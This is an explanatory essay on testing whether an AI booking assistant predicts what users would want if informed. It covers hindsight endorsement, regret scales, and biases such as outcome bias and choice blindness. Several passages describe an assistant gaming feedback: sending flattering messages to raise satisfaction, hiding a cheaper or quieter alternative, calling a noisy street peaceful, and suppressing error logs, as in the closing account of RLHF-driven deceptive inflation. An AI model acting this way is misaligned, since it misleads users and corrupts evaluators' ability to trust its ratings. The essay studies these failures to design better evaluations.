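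An assistant that predicts the national brand for exactly 90 shoppers matches the group figure, but it may have picked the wrong 90, since a correct total only loosely limits how many individual predictions are wrong. Dividing people into smaller groups makes the check harder to pass by luck. An assistant that expected a little information to reduce everyone's support for the tax cut slightly might get the national total right but be wrong about both liberals and conservatives. Separate figures for each group would reveal this. The tester can keep dividing by age, income or past purchases, but eventually each group contains too few informed people to give a reliable figure.

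When the assistant and the estimate disagree, either may be wrong. Pharmacists may care less about brands than other people, and some of the effect that a regression attributes to knowledge may be due to temperament. Before concluding that the assistant caused a small discrepancy, a tester should get a second estimate from a method with different weaknesses, such as an experiment that gives the facts to a random sample of ordinary shoppers. The tester can also use this experiment to check whether the assistant picked the right 90 people, if its prediction for each shopper was recorded beforehand and left unchanged.

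## Asking people afterwards whether they are glad

Pharmacists' shopping and deliberative polls give figures for groups, but Dana can answer for herself once her stay is over. By then she knows how loud the drilling was, how well her earplugs worked and how she felt the next day, none of which she could have learned just from being told about the builders. Measuring hindsight endorsement only requires a message after checkout asking whether she is glad she had that room.

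Asking people afterwards whether they are glad of a choice is easy and respects their own judgement. But people are often glad of a choice for reasons that have little to do with whether anyone correctly predicted what they would want if informed.

### Consent after the event

Philosophers have asked whether later approval can justify overriding someone's wishes. Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, used actual consent to determine when one person may coerce another mainly for that person's own good. Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, reproduces her condition, which is that the person must consent beforehand, consent explicitly afterwards, or be disposed afterwards to consent when asked or when given a relevant piece of information. The disposition to consent when given relevant information comes close to an informed preference, because it covers people who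 would approve if they learned a fact they still lack.

One objection to asking afterwards is that an intervention can produce the consent that is supposed to justify it. In *Transforming Others*, Howard (2015) discusses an example from John Rawls in which a psychiatrist considers a treatment, such as shock therapy, that will make a patient give up one philosophical belief for another. The patient may later sincerely endorse both the new belief and the treatment. But if the treatment simply implanted that endorsement, it is hard to see how the endorsement could justify the treatment.

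Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, replied that consent given in advance has the same weakness. A mad scientist could brainwash people into agreeing to something beforehand, yet nobody concludes from this that advance consent never counts. Chwang judges consent by whether it came about through the person's own reasoning. If a stranger drags a pedestrian back from an unsafe bridge and then explains the danger, the pedestrian can still decide whether he minds. Howard points out that all our values have causes. A child who hated piano lessons may grow up to value music for good reasons, even though the lessons made that possible.

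An assistant can raise its score by mildly influencing how people feel about its choices. Suppose it books the $90 room and then sends Dana a cheerful message about the $40 she saved. If the message makes her glad, the assistant gains a point without having predicted what she would want. Someone unconnected with the assistant should write the follow-up question, and the tester should record what the assistant tells her between the booking and the question.

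### The paper and the implant

A reasonable person can be glad of a choice that was a mistake, even when nobody manipulates the answer. Harman (2009) explained how in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* by comparing two arguments.

In the first example, Harman is deciding whether to work on a paper in the evening or go to a film. If she works, she will be glad tomorrow that she did, so she concludes that she should work. This seems like good reasoning.

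In the second, parents are deciding whether their deaf baby, Stevie, should have a cochlear implant, a device that would let him perceive speech. They expect that without it he will grow up to be a happy deaf adult whose deafness has helped to shape his character, interests and friendships. They also expect to love him as he is and not to wish he had become someone very different. They conclude that they should refuse the implant because they will be glad they did. The argument has the same form as the one about the paper, but Harman thought it was clearly worse.

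She used "glad" to mean preferring what happened to what would have happened otherwise, which doesn't require feeling happy. A follow-up survey should probably ask about this preference directly, because Dana might be in an excellent mood after her trip and still wish she had taken the other room.

Harman set aside cases where the later gladness would be unreasonable or rest on misleading evidence, such as if a drug made people delighted with terrible decisions. This exclusion would not cover Stevie's parents, since they would fully understand their situation.

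The two arguments seem to rely on a principle that Harman called Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer it, and that she will then be in no worse a position to know the facts and judge what is valuable. A tester who treats hindsight endorsement as the correct answer makes a similar assumption, because the tester lets the later Dana decide what the earlier Dana would have wanted if she had known the facts.

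A principle like this is fairly plausible for beliefs. Beliefs are supposed to be true, and the truth about a given matter doesn't change, so a later self who knows at least as much can serve as an expert. Preferences differ because they can reasonably change without any new information. Stevie's parents can't yet love the adult he will become. Once they do, they can reasonably prefer that he be who he is, even if they accept that another life would have been better for him. But that later love gives them no reason to refuse the implant while he is a baby.

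Harman assumed that being deaf is worse than being hearing. Howard and many deaf people reject this assumption, and Howard thinks the parents may reach the right decision by bad reasoning. In Harman's other main example, a fourteen-year-old considers having a baby now, knowing she will love the child and won't wish the child had never existed. Nearly everyone agrees she should wait.

In *Replies*, Wallace discusses the same example, which comes from Derek Parfit. Wallace thinks the mother's attachment to her child prevents her from wishing, all things considered, that she had decided differently, but doesn't justify her decision. Wallace uses this point against Bernard Williams's argument about the painter Gauguin, who left his family to work in the South Seas. A successful Gauguin might be unable to regret leaving, because his life as an artist depended on it, but that wouldn't show he was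 right to go.

### Glad whichever way it went

If the fourteen-year-old waits and has a different child in her twenties, she will love that child too and be glad she waited. Harman observed that the same reasoning supports both having a baby now and not having one now, so at least one of the conclusions must be false. Whichever option she takes, her being glad later can't show that it was the better one.

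A tester would face the same difficulty. One adviser might tell every teenager to have a baby now, and another might tell them all to wait. If the teenagers follow the advice and the tester later asks whether they are glad, both advisers could score nearly 100%.

Asking how glad people are doesn't solve this, as an example from Harman shows. Mary has four children and is just managing to balance her family and her career. A fifth child would leave all of them considerably worse off, and she knows she shouldn't have one. If she has the child, she will find the thought of the child not existing unbearable, whereas if she doesn't, she will be mildly satisfied with a prudent decision. She would therefore give the worse choice a higher score on a scale of one to ten.

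This also happens in ordinary decisions. In Howard's example, you choose between working on a paper and catching up with an old friend. Either way, you are glad afterwards, whether of the progress or of the conversation. Dana might likewise be glad she took the $130 room because she slept well, or glad she took the $90 room because the earplugs worked and she saved $40.

Part of the explanation may be that people know the life they have had in detail and the alternative only vaguely. *Retrospection* (2016) argues that it can be rational to respond more strongly to the particular facts that give us reasons than to merely knowing that such reasons exist. Dana remembers the owner's stories at breakfast and the view from the window. She knows that the other hotel would have had its own attractions, but not what they were. If the argument is right, her preference for the stay she had needn't be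 a mistake, which makes it harder for a tester to correct.

### Consulting the other future

Harman still counted gladness as evidence. She thought that people are usually glad of a choice because it was the better one, as with the paper, so their gladness gives them a good reason to believe it was better unless something defeats that reason. The defeaters she lists include misleading evidence, love for someone whose existence or character depends on the choice, and an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

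These are much less common in hotel bookings than in decisions about children, and a tester can look for them. Harman's later article, *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015), recommends asking people what their judgement is based on. If Dana says she is glad of the $90 room because the noise didn't bother her, that is some evidence of how much noise matters to her. If she says she is glad because she met her future husband in the lift, the tester has learned nothing about whether she would have booked the room after hearing about the builders.

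Howard is more sceptical, and concludes from the same examples that being glad of one option is, on its own, no reason to think it was the right one. On this view, we also have to consider how the person would feel in the other possible futures.

Howard illustrates this with a story about an old circus clown whose father broke his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The clown approves of what his father did. But the injury ruled out many of the lives he might have had, and he may have come to prefer what remained because it was all he could have. If his father had left his legs alone, he would also have been glad, and there would be no such reason to doubt his approval. The comparison therefore favours leaving his legs alone.

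The choice is simplest when someone would be glad of one option and would regret the other. If Harman would be glad to have worked on the paper and sorry to have gone to the film, she should work. Stevie would probably be glad either way, so Howard concludes that Stevie's future attitudes don't settle the matter and that his parents have to decide on other grounds. Even in the simplest cases, Harman leaves open whether someone might reasonably regret the better option, perhaps because of an aversion that develops only afterwards.

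Howard is writing about which decisions parents may make for their children, but a tester can borrow the idea. One answer from Dana isn't enough, because the tester also needs to know whether she would have been glad of the other room, where she didn't sleep. The proposal identifies the right comparison but requires another counterfactual answer. A randomised trial could at least compare groups. If 85% of travellers sent to the quiet room are glad and 82% of those sent to the noisy one are too, the tester knows that a "yes" from either group means very little.

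### How much a "yes" is worth

Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 bookings, each based on a prediction of what the traveller would want if informed, and 700 of those predictions are right. Before hearing from a traveller, the tester should give the prediction a 70% chance of being right.

Suppose that travellers are glad 90% of the time when the prediction was right and 75% of the time when it was wrong. Then 630 travellers with a right prediction are glad, as are 225 with a wrong one, for a total of 855. The prediction was right for 630 of these 855, so hearing that a traveller is glad raises the chance that the prediction was right from 70% to about 74%.

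If people were glad only 20% of the time when the prediction was wrong, there would be 60 glad travellers from the second group instead of 225. The prediction would then be right for 630 of 690 glad travellers, or about 91%. In general, with a starting chance p,

chance that the prediction was right, given a "yes" = p × g₁ / [p × g₁ + (1 − p) × g₀]

where g₁ is the share of people who are glad when the prediction was right and g₀ is the share who are glad when it was wrong. When the two shares are equal, the answer is just p, so the survey adds nothing even if 99% of people are glad. A company that reports a satisfaction rate without an estimate of g₀ has left out the number needed to interpret it.

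A "no" is more informative here than a "yes". In the first case, 145 travellers are not glad, and the prediction was right for 70 of them. A "no" therefore lowers the chance that the prediction was right from 70% to about 48%, while a "yes" raises it by only four points.

The overlap also makes it hard to compare assistants. If 90% of travellers are pleased when the assistant is right and 75% when it is wrong, an assistant that is right 70% of the time will please 85.5% of travellers, and one that is right 90% of the time will please 88.5%. A tester would need about 2,000 bookings per assistant for an 80% chance of detecting this difference statistically. If only 20% were pleased when the assistant is wrong, the tester would need about 140. The less accurate assistant might well please more travellers if it sent them to hotels with better breakfasts.

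These percentages are invented. To find the real ones, a tester would need some travellers whose informed choices are already known, such as people who read the facts and then chose before their stay.

### What outcomes do to judgement

Psychologists have found several ways that people's later judgements differ from their earlier ones. Some make people view whatever they chose more favourably, while others depend on how things turned out.

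In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to rate the quality of other people's decisions, many of them medical. In one case, a surgeon operates on a man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. Some students read that the man recovered and others that he died. The students knew everything the surgeon knew, and the outcome was no evidence of whether the risk had been worth taking. They still rated the decision more highly when the patient lived.

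This is outcome bias. In 2023, Aiyer and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 692 people and found a difference of 0.77 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 in the original. The bias appeared even among people who thought outcomes shouldn't count, so a tester can't remove it just by asking Dana to ignore how the night went. It may also affect raters who see a simulated outcome.

Hindsight bias changes what people think they could have foreseen. In 1975, Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. In a further experiment, the effect persisted even when people were asked to answer as if they didn't know the outcome. Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies of hindsight bias in 2004 and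 found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations.

Hindsight bias is a particular problem when a tester asks, "What would you have booked if you had known about the builders?" After a terrible night, Dana may feel that she would obviously have taken any warning to mean hours of drilling. But she might have read the same warning beforehand, assumed that the windows were thick and kept the cheap room. In that case, the bias would make a prediction that she would have booked the $130 room look right when it was wrong. After an easy night, the bias could make the same prediction look wrong when it was right.

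### What choosing does to preference

People may also come to like something more because they chose it. In 1956, Jack Brehm had women rate household appliances, choose one of two as a gift, and then rate them again. On average, ratings rose for the chosen appliance and fell for the rejected one. Psychologists repeated this result many times and generally took it to show that choosing changes preferences.

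In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that the same pattern can appear when preferences don't change at all. Suppose Dana slightly prefers one hotel to another but gives both seven out of ten, because her ratings are too imprecise to show the difference. When she then chooses the first hotel, her choice reveals her preference, and her next ratings are more likely to show it too. The gap between the ratings can therefore grow while her preference stays the same. To show this, Chen and Risen had some people rate the items twice before choosing. The gap between the two items' ratings still tended to widen in favor of the one people later chose, even though the choice couldn't have caused it.

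In 2021, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman combined 43 newer studies designed to avoid the problem and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations. So choosing does seem to change preferences, although the older experiments weren't good evidence of it. The effect makes people gladder of whichever option they picked, so it raises both shares in the calculation and brings them closer together.

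People's tendency to rate an option more highly after choosing it may be weaker when an assistant does the choosing. In 2010, Tali Sharot and colleagues had people choose between holiday destinations without being able to see which was which. People later rated the destination they believed they had chosen more highly, but their ratings showed no such change when a computer made the choice. If this carries over to hotels, travellers who pick their own room will be gladder than those whose assistant picked it, so comparing the two groups' answers directly would be misleading.

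People can even endorse a choice they never made. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than about a quarter of these swaps. When they missed one, they explained why they preferred the face they had rejected, sometimes mentioning features that only that face had. The team later found similar results with shoppers tasting jam and smelling tea, who noticed fewer than a third of the swaps.

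This effect, known as choice blindness, is probably weaker when $40 and a night's sleep are at stake. But if an assistant changes a small part of a request, such as the type of bed, the traveller may later sincerely explain why she wanted it that way. The tester should compare her answer with the original request, since she may misremember what she asked for.

### What she remembers, and when

Dana's answer also depends on which parts of the stay she remembers. In 1993, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had 32 men put a hand in water at an uncomfortable 14°C for a minute. In another trial, the men did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to a still unpleasant 15°C. When they had to repeat one of the trials, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, even though it involved more discomfort in total.

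The usual explanation is that people judge an experience largely by its most intense moment and its end, and give little weight to how long it lasted. Donald Redelmeier and colleagues reported similar results in 2003 from a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients. For a randomly chosen half, the doctors left the tip of the instrument in place for a short time at the end, which made the procedure longer but its last moments less painful. These patients rated the whole experience 4.4 out of 10 for unpleasantness, compared with 4.9 for the others.

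This bias can raise or lower the score. Dana may be gladder after five hours of drilling and an excellent breakfast than after one hour of drilling and an argument over the bill. A company could therefore raise its score by giving guests a voucher at checkout, without predicting their preferences any better.

The answer can also depend on when the survey takes place. Dana may be furious at one in the morning, resigned at breakfast, and fond of the trip a month later. Chwang considers a related objection to subsequent consent, that people can change their minds repeatedly and no moment is obviously the one that counts. He replies that people also change their minds before an intervention, and that wishful thinking can distort consent given in advance just as nostalgia can distort consent given later. That may be enough to defend subsequent consent, but knowing that both answers can be wrong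 doesn't help a tester much. The sensible precaution is to decide when to ask before seeing any results.

### The odds and the luck

After a stay or a journey, people have usually learned both facts that were available when they chose and what then happened by chance. Only the available facts bear on whether the assistant predicted their informed preference, so the failed concrete delivery didn't count.

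Suppose Dana books a cheap flight with a short connection. The airline's records show that one in three passengers misses the connection, and a safer flight costs $40 more. If Dana would have paid the extra $40 had she known this, a system that predicted she would want the safer flight was correct, even if she makes her connection and is glad she saved the money.

Gladness can be completely uninformative in a case like this. Suppose the assistant predicts that 1,000 travellers would keep the cheap flight if they knew the odds, and it is right about 700 of them. All 1,000 take the flight. If travellers are glad exactly when they make the connection, two-thirds of each group will be glad, or about 467 of the 700 and 200 of the other 300. The prediction was right for 467 of the 667 glad travellers, which is 70%, the same as for all 1,000.

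Bad luck can also leave people less informed. Someone who misses a connection that only one passenger in a hundred misses may decide that nobody should ever book it. She might happily have taken the risk if she had been told the true odds beforehand.

Philosophers make a similar distinction between welcoming a result and approving of the decision behind it. In one of Chwang's examples, a prankster throws someone's bag into a river, and neither knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into the bag. The owner can be glad of how things turned out and still demand compensation. Howard imagines a parent who gambles a child's college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child may be happy to have the money without thinking the parent was right to gamble.

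A tester can reduce the effect of luck by comparing travellers who had the same luck. Among those who missed the connection, people who would have accepted the odds may be more forgiving than people who wouldn't, so their answers could still help show who would have accepted them. The tester should also tell everyone the one-in-three figure before asking, because travellers can't learn it from a single journey. Outcome bias would remain, since everyone in this group would be answering with a missed flight in mind.

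It would be better to tell a random group of travellers the odds on the day before departure and let them switch flights at the original price difference, because nobody would yet have missed a plane.

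## Measuring regret

A tester could measure how much better the other room would have been for Dana, instead of asking whether she is glad of hers. Economists and computer scientists often do this by comparing the values of the options. Doctors and psychologists more often ask people whether they wish they had chosen differently. Both groups call the result regret, but the two measures can give opposite results for the same booking.

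### The sum and the feeling

Calculated regret depends only on what the options are worth:

calculated regret = value of the best available option − value of the chosen option

Suppose Dana values a quiet night at $150 and a night next to the builders at $80. She would be $20 better off booking the quiet room for $130 and $10 worse off booking the noisy one for $90. The calculated regret of booking the noisy room is therefore $30.

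Felt regret is Dana's report that she wishes she had chosen differently. If she never finds out about the $130 room, she may decide that the whole city is noisy and report no regret, even though the calculated regret is still $30.

She can also regret a sensible choice. Suppose the builders work at night only one night in ten. The cheap room then leaves her $60 better off nine times out of ten and $10 worse off the tenth time, an average gain of $53, compared with a guaranteed $20. If she gets the tenth night, she may regret the booking bitterly. The tester would calculate her regret as $30 based on what happened, but as zero based on the odds she faced. In *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks*, Knox uses a lottery to separate the best decision from the best outcome, and measures regret against the best decision. Regret should be measured the same way for an informed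 preference, since the assistant could have known the odds but not the result.

If the values are what Dana would pay for each room once she knew the facts, calculated regret has an advantage over counting correct predictions because it shows how much each mistake cost her. It is zero when she gets the room she would want if informed. An assistant that errs only when the two rooms are nearly tied would rightly score well.

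### The room she did not sleep in

Knox and his collaborators used a delivery game in which they had set the points for every move, so they knew the best possible score from any position and could calculate regret. They showed people pairs of short stretches of play and asked which was better. Regret explained the answers better than the points collected during each stretch did.

Hotel rooms have no assigned point values. After the stay, Dana can say what her night was worth, but she can only guess what the other room would have been worth. Assigning rooms at random doesn't solve this, because a trial can produce the same figures for different levels of regret. Suppose a trial finds that each of two rooms leaves half of its guests $40 better off and the other half no better off. If the same people would enjoy both rooms, nobody would gain by switching, and average regret is zero. If the people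 who would enjoy one room are exactly those who wouldn't enjoy the other, half of the guests in each would gain $40 by switching, and average regret is $20.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, studied ways of scoring decisions that include the results of options not taken. One example is a formula that David Bell proposed in 1982:

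utility = y + 1 − e^(−λ(y − y′))

Here y is the result of the chosen option, y′ is the result of the other option, and λ is a positive number that sets how strongly the comparison counts. If λ is 0.05 and the two results differ by $30, choosing the better option adds about 0.8 to the score, and choosing the worse one subtracts about 3.5.

Critics had argued that such scores lead to incoherent choices. Koch and colleagues proved that these scores satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice if preferences cover the results of all the options, not only the result that happened. A company could therefore coherently judge it worse for its assistant to spoil a good booking than to leave a bad one alone.

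The missing data remain a problem. Koch and colleagues cite an earlier result that a tester can work out the average score from observed outcomes only if the formula adds a separate term for each option's result. Neither Bell's formula nor calculated regret has that form. A tester who wants calculated regret has to make assumptions about how the two values are related, or ask informed people to price both rooms before they travel, much as Allcott and Taubinsky did with light bulbs.

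### Asking patients

Felt regret is easier to collect, and medicine has a standard questionnaire for it. In *Validation of a Decision Regret Scale*, Brehaut, O'Connor and colleagues (2003) tested its five statements on four groups of patients who had faced different decisions. Three are favourable: the decision was right, it was wise, and the patient would make the same choice again. The other two are that the patient regrets the choice and that it did a lot of harm.

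*More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict* explains the scoring. Patients answer each statement from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). The researcher subtracts 1 from each answer, multiplies by 25, reverses the scores for the two unfavourable statements and averages the five scores. A result of 0 means no regret and 100 means the most possible. If Dana agreed with the three favourable statements, disagreed that she regretted the room and strongly disagreed that it had harmed her, she would score 25, 25, 25, 25 and 0, for an average of 20.

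Brehaut and colleagues found that people answered the five statements consistently, with reliability between 0.81 and 0.92 out of a maximum of 1. Patients with more regret were less satisfied with the decision (correlations of −0.40 to −0.60) and had felt more conflicted about it (0.31 to 0.52). *Assessing decision regret in caregivers of deceased German people with cancer* points out that this first validation didn't check whether the same person gets a similar score on another day. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) later checked this in *Psychometric Evaluation of the Chinese Version of the Decision Regret Scale* and found acceptable agreement of 0.71, where 1 is perfect.

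These checks compare the scale with itself or with other things patients report. They don't show whether patients with low scores got what they would have wanted if informed. None of the five statements is about what the patient knew, so someone who never heard of a better treatment can answer honestly and score zero.

The amount of regret measured also depends on how the question is asked. In *Psychological distress does not predict decisional regret in patients undergoing spinal reconstruction*, 41% of patients had no regret on the five-statement scale, but 63% of the same group had none on a single question. Asking about regret can even cause it. *Unexpected Outcomes of Measuring Decision Regret* (Oman, Durand and colleagues, 2022) describes a breast cancer patient who came to feel regret when researchers asked her about it.

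### Better informed, but no less regretful

Average regret scores in medical studies are typically around 15 out of 100, and many patients score zero. *Decision regret after external beam radiotherapy and high dose-rate brachytherapy boost* surveyed 108 men at least two years after treatment for prostate cancer, and found that 49% scored zero and the median was 5. Better advice can't lower the scores of patients who are already at zero. Some groups do report a lot of regret, including the Canadians in *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret*.

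Trials of decision aids show how much this could hide. A decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that explains the benefits and harms of a patient's options and helps the patient decide which matter most. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a Cochrane review, combined 209 randomised trials with more than 107,000 participants. The aids raised knowledge test scores by about 12 points out of 100. Patients with an aid were also about 75% more likely to make choices that matched their informed values, in the 21 studies that measured this. Yet regret fell by only 1.2 points in the 22 studies that measured it, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 3.1 to a rise of 0.6.

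If felt regret closely tracked whether people got what they would want if informed, it should probably have fallen more. But a real benefit could fit within that interval. If an aid changed the choice of one patient in ten and spared each of those patients 20 points of regret, the average would fall by only 2 points. Informed patients also know more about the treatments they turned down, which gives them more to regret. A tester comparing two assistants by felt regret alone could easily miss a large difference in how well they predict.

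### Testing the decision itself

Some medical researchers test the decision instead. A decision quality measure usually covers whether the patient knew the important facts and whether the treatment fitted what the patient wanted. For Dana, a tester would ask whether she knew about the builders when she booked, and whether she got the room she said she wanted.

Both parts are necessary, as a study of lung cancer screening shows. In *Development and psychometric evaluation of a decision quality instrument for lung cancer*, Tan, Lopez-Olivo and colleagues (2026) surveyed 264 people who had recently had a scan. Nearly 93% said they had wanted it, so by that standard almost everyone got the right care. But only 12.5% knew how many people with an abnormal result turn out to have cancer, and only 2.7% knew how much screening reduces the chance of dying from it. Tan and colleagues left this last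 question out of their knowledge score because it barely distinguished the best-informed patients from the least informed. That is a normal way to build a test, but it excluded a fact that could well change someone's mind about a scan.

People may also describe their wishes differently after treatment. *Measuring decision quality* reports that 89% of breast cancer patients had surgery that matched their goals, but the patients stated those goals in a survey after the operation. Some may have come to value whatever their operation achieved.

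Recording the preference first is better. In *Informed, Patient-Centered Decisions Associated with Better Health Outcomes in Orthopedics*, Sepucha, Atlas and colleagues (2018) followed patients with joint and back problems. According to the team's conference abstract, *Shared Decision Making in Orthopedic Care Enhances Health Outcomes*, patients took a knowledge test and named their preferred treatment a week after seeing a specialist. Those who scored at least 60% and then got that treatment counted as having made an informed decision. HCPLive, a medical news site, reported that 5.2% of them had regrets, compared with 15.0% of the rest. This is encouraging, but the researchers didn't assign patients to be well informed, and those who were may also have been healthier or had better doctors.

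These measures have no agreed version. *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care* (Sprosen, Re and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 systematic reviews and found that researchers test knowledge far more often than whether choices fit people's values. In one review, 60 of 86 trials measured knowledge and 13 measured fit.

The knowledge questions mainly help a tester decide whose choices can serve as right answers. They don't show what people who failed them would have chosen if informed.

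### Returns and cancellations

People also act on regret, for example by returning a jacket or cancelling one hotel and booking another. Companies already record these actions, so collecting this data doesn't require a questionnaire.

But a cancellation shows only that switching was worth the money and effort to the traveller. If Dana would be $20 better off in the other room and cancelling costs $25, she will keep her room and appear satisfied. Even a free cancellation takes some effort, and people forget deadlines. Dana is also likely to start regretting her choice at one in the morning, when it is too late to cancel.

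People sometimes cancel or return things without having made a mistake. Some shoppers order a jacket in three sizes, intending to return two. A business traveller may hold two rooms until a meeting is confirmed, or cancel a room and rebook it because the price has dropped. Two customers with identical preferences can also have very different return rates because one lives much closer to a post office.

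Cancellations are more informative in a trial like the one suggested for the flights, where a random group of travellers hears the news before the trip and everyone can switch at the original prices. The tester, not the assistant, should run the cancellation page, because an assistant could lower its cancellation rate by making the button hard to find.

### What else changes regret

Regret often depends on whether people think of themselves as having acted. In *What You See is What You Regret*, Petrova, Madibekov and colleagues recall a 1982 example from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Mr Paul considers swapping his shares for better ones but keeps them. Mr George owns the better shares but swaps them for the ones Mr Paul has. They end up with the same shares, but people expect Mr George to feel worse. In 1995, Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec argued that people regret their actions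 more at first, but regret the things they failed to do more in the long run. A survey the morning after checkout and another a year later could therefore rank the same two assistants differently.

Petrova and colleagues also found that regret depends on which alternatives people have in mind. In one experiment, 48 people played a mining game in which they picked one of 36 blocks to try to find an emerald. In some rounds they first had to shortlist between one and 16 blocks, which had no effect on their chances. When they lost, they reported about 7 points more regret out of 100 in rounds with a shortlist than in rounds without one. Longer shortlists produced less regret than shorter ones. Players also regretted not choosing the winning block more than they regretted choosing their own, though both questions were about the same loss. Dana may likewise give different answers to "Do you regret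 booking this room?" and "Do you regret not booking the other one?"

Hiding an alternative doesn't always reduce regret. In four studies, *The One That Got Away* found that people were more likely to feel regret when they didn't see how an option they had turned down would have worked out, because they imagined it as better than it was. If Dana nearly booked another hotel, she may imagine a perfect night there, and learning that its walls are thin would make her feel better. This wouldn't apply if she never knew the hotel existed, because she wouldn't imagine staying there.

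People may also play down regret to justify what they did. *Decision regret after partial nephrectomy for benign small renal masses* surveyed 58 patients who had part of a kidney removed because of a growth that turned out to be harmless. Of these, 52 said they would make the same choice again, but 17 said they would have preferred a biopsy first, so at least 11 said both. Someone can consistently want a biopsy and still think surgery was reasonable given what the doctors knew. These answers also fit the idea that people defend a choice they can't undo, but the survey can't show whether that is the reason.

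Finally, the people with the most regret may not answer questions about it. In *Prevalence and determinants of decision regret in long-term prostate cancer survivors*, the 113 men who skipped the regret questions had a lower quality of life than those who answered, and their cancer had more often spread beyond the prostate. *Regret concerning treatment decisions in patients with primary or secondary brain tumors* suggests that regret was probably more common among patients who didn't return the questionnaire.

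People who don't respond don't always have worse outcomes. *Characteristics and outcomes of patients who did not respond* followed up patients missing from a Norwegian register of back surgery and found that the operation had worked as well for them as for the others. But even then, only 64 of the 140 missing patients answered. If 60 of 100 travellers reply to a survey and six report regret, the true number could be from six to 46. The 40 who didn't reply probably include travellers who deleted the app after a terrible night.

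### Scoring well without predicting well

Suppose 1,000 travellers ask for a decent room under $150. If they knew the facts, 700 would want the quiet $130 room and 300 would want the noisy $90 one. One assistant books the $130 room for everybody and never mentions the other. A second assistant correctly predicts which room each traveller would want and books it.

Suppose 2% of people in the quiet room report regret, and 20% of people in the noisy room do, even though they would have chosen it. The first assistant gets 20 reports of regret. The second gets 14 from the quiet room and 60 from the noisy one, or 74 in total. Judged on felt regret, the assistant that was right about everyone looks almost four times as bad as the one that was wrong about 300 people. Those 300 each paid $40 more than they would have wanted, but they slept well and don't know there was a cheaper room. Calculated regret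 would rank the two assistants correctly.

Something similar could happen in higher-stakes decisions. Andersen, Butler and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence of long-term decision regret and associated risk factors*, surveyed 748 people, mostly relatives, who had made decisions for patients too ill to decide for themselves. Six months later, regret was about 10 points higher if the patient had died or was severely disabled. In a separate analysis that left out how patients fared, regret was about 6 points higher where doctors had limited life support before the patient died. These are only associations, and the analyses explained little of the variation in regret. But an advice system trained to minimise relatives' regret could learn to recommend continuing treatment, even for patients who would have refused it.

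To catch an assistant that hides alternatives, a tester could show a random sample of each assistant's customers the room they didn't get, with its price and an honest description of the noise, before asking about regret. Any of the 300 overpaying travellers in the sample would then know what they had missed. Seeing the other room may itself produce some regret, so the tester should use the same wording for both assistants' customers.

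## Approval ratings collected by AI products

Most AI products ask for a rating before users have experienced the results. Many chatbots put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply, and a booking assistant might ask for stars as soon as the payment goes through, before the traveller has slept in the room and could regret choosing it. Companies use these immediate ratings to compare versions of an assistant and to train new ones.

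### What a thumbs-up records

When Dana gives a booking a thumbs-up, she is reporting how good she thinks it is. She hasn't seen the room, so her rating depends on what she believes about it, and much of that comes from the assistant she is rating.

Suppose that a quiet night is worth $150 to Dana and a noisy one $80, and that she assumes a one in ten chance of noise if nobody mentions it. As calculated earlier, she then expects an average gain of $53 from the $90 room.

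| What the assistant does | What Dana expects to gain when she rates it | What she actually gains |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the builders and books the $130 room | $20 | $20 |
| Books the $90 room without mentioning the builders | $53 | −$10 |
| Books the $90 room and calls the street peaceful | $60 | −$10 |

If Dana's rating rises with what she expects to gain, she rates the honest assistant lowest of the three, although it is the only one that books the room she would want if informed. Leaving out the builders raises her rating because she assumes the hotel matches her idea of an average one. Calling the street peaceful removes the little doubt she had left.

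She may also rate the honest assistant lower just for bringing bad news, or rate the others higher for being quick and cheerful. A single click doesn't show which of these she was rating.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF does with ratings like these. In their model, a person compares two of an AI system's attempts at a task but sees only part of each. The person estimates how good each attempt was by averaging over what might have happened, given what they saw. They usually prefer the attempt with the higher estimate, and do so more reliably when the difference is larger. Standard RLHF treats these preferences as if the person had seen everything, so with enough comparisons it favours the system that looks best to the rater, which may not be the one that is best.

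An attempt's overestimation error is the amount by which it looks better than it is, and its underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse. Lang and colleagues used these errors to define two ways in which a trained system can fail compared with a reference system:

- Deceptive inflation: the trained system has a larger average overestimation error than the reference system, and it looks better to the rater.
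- Overjustification: the trained system has a smaller average underestimation error than the reference system, but it is actually worse.

Silently booking the $90 room is deceptive inflation. It looks to Dana like a gain of $53 but is a loss of $10, so she overestimates it by $63. She doesn't overestimate the honest booking, but she likes it less.

Overjustification is less obviously a failure, because it leaves the rater better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser going through last week's work in detail. The adviser gets a more accurate idea of how much the student has done, but they have no time left to plan what to do next.

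Both failures appear in their example of an assistant that installs software while the user sees only a log. If an installation fails and the assistant suppresses the error message, the user can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install the program. If the user thinks hiding is unlikely, training rewards the assistant for hiding errors. In another version, a successful installation leaves no message, and a suspicious user may think the assistant skipped it. Training can then reward the assistant for proving it did the work by printing a long log that the user would rather not read.

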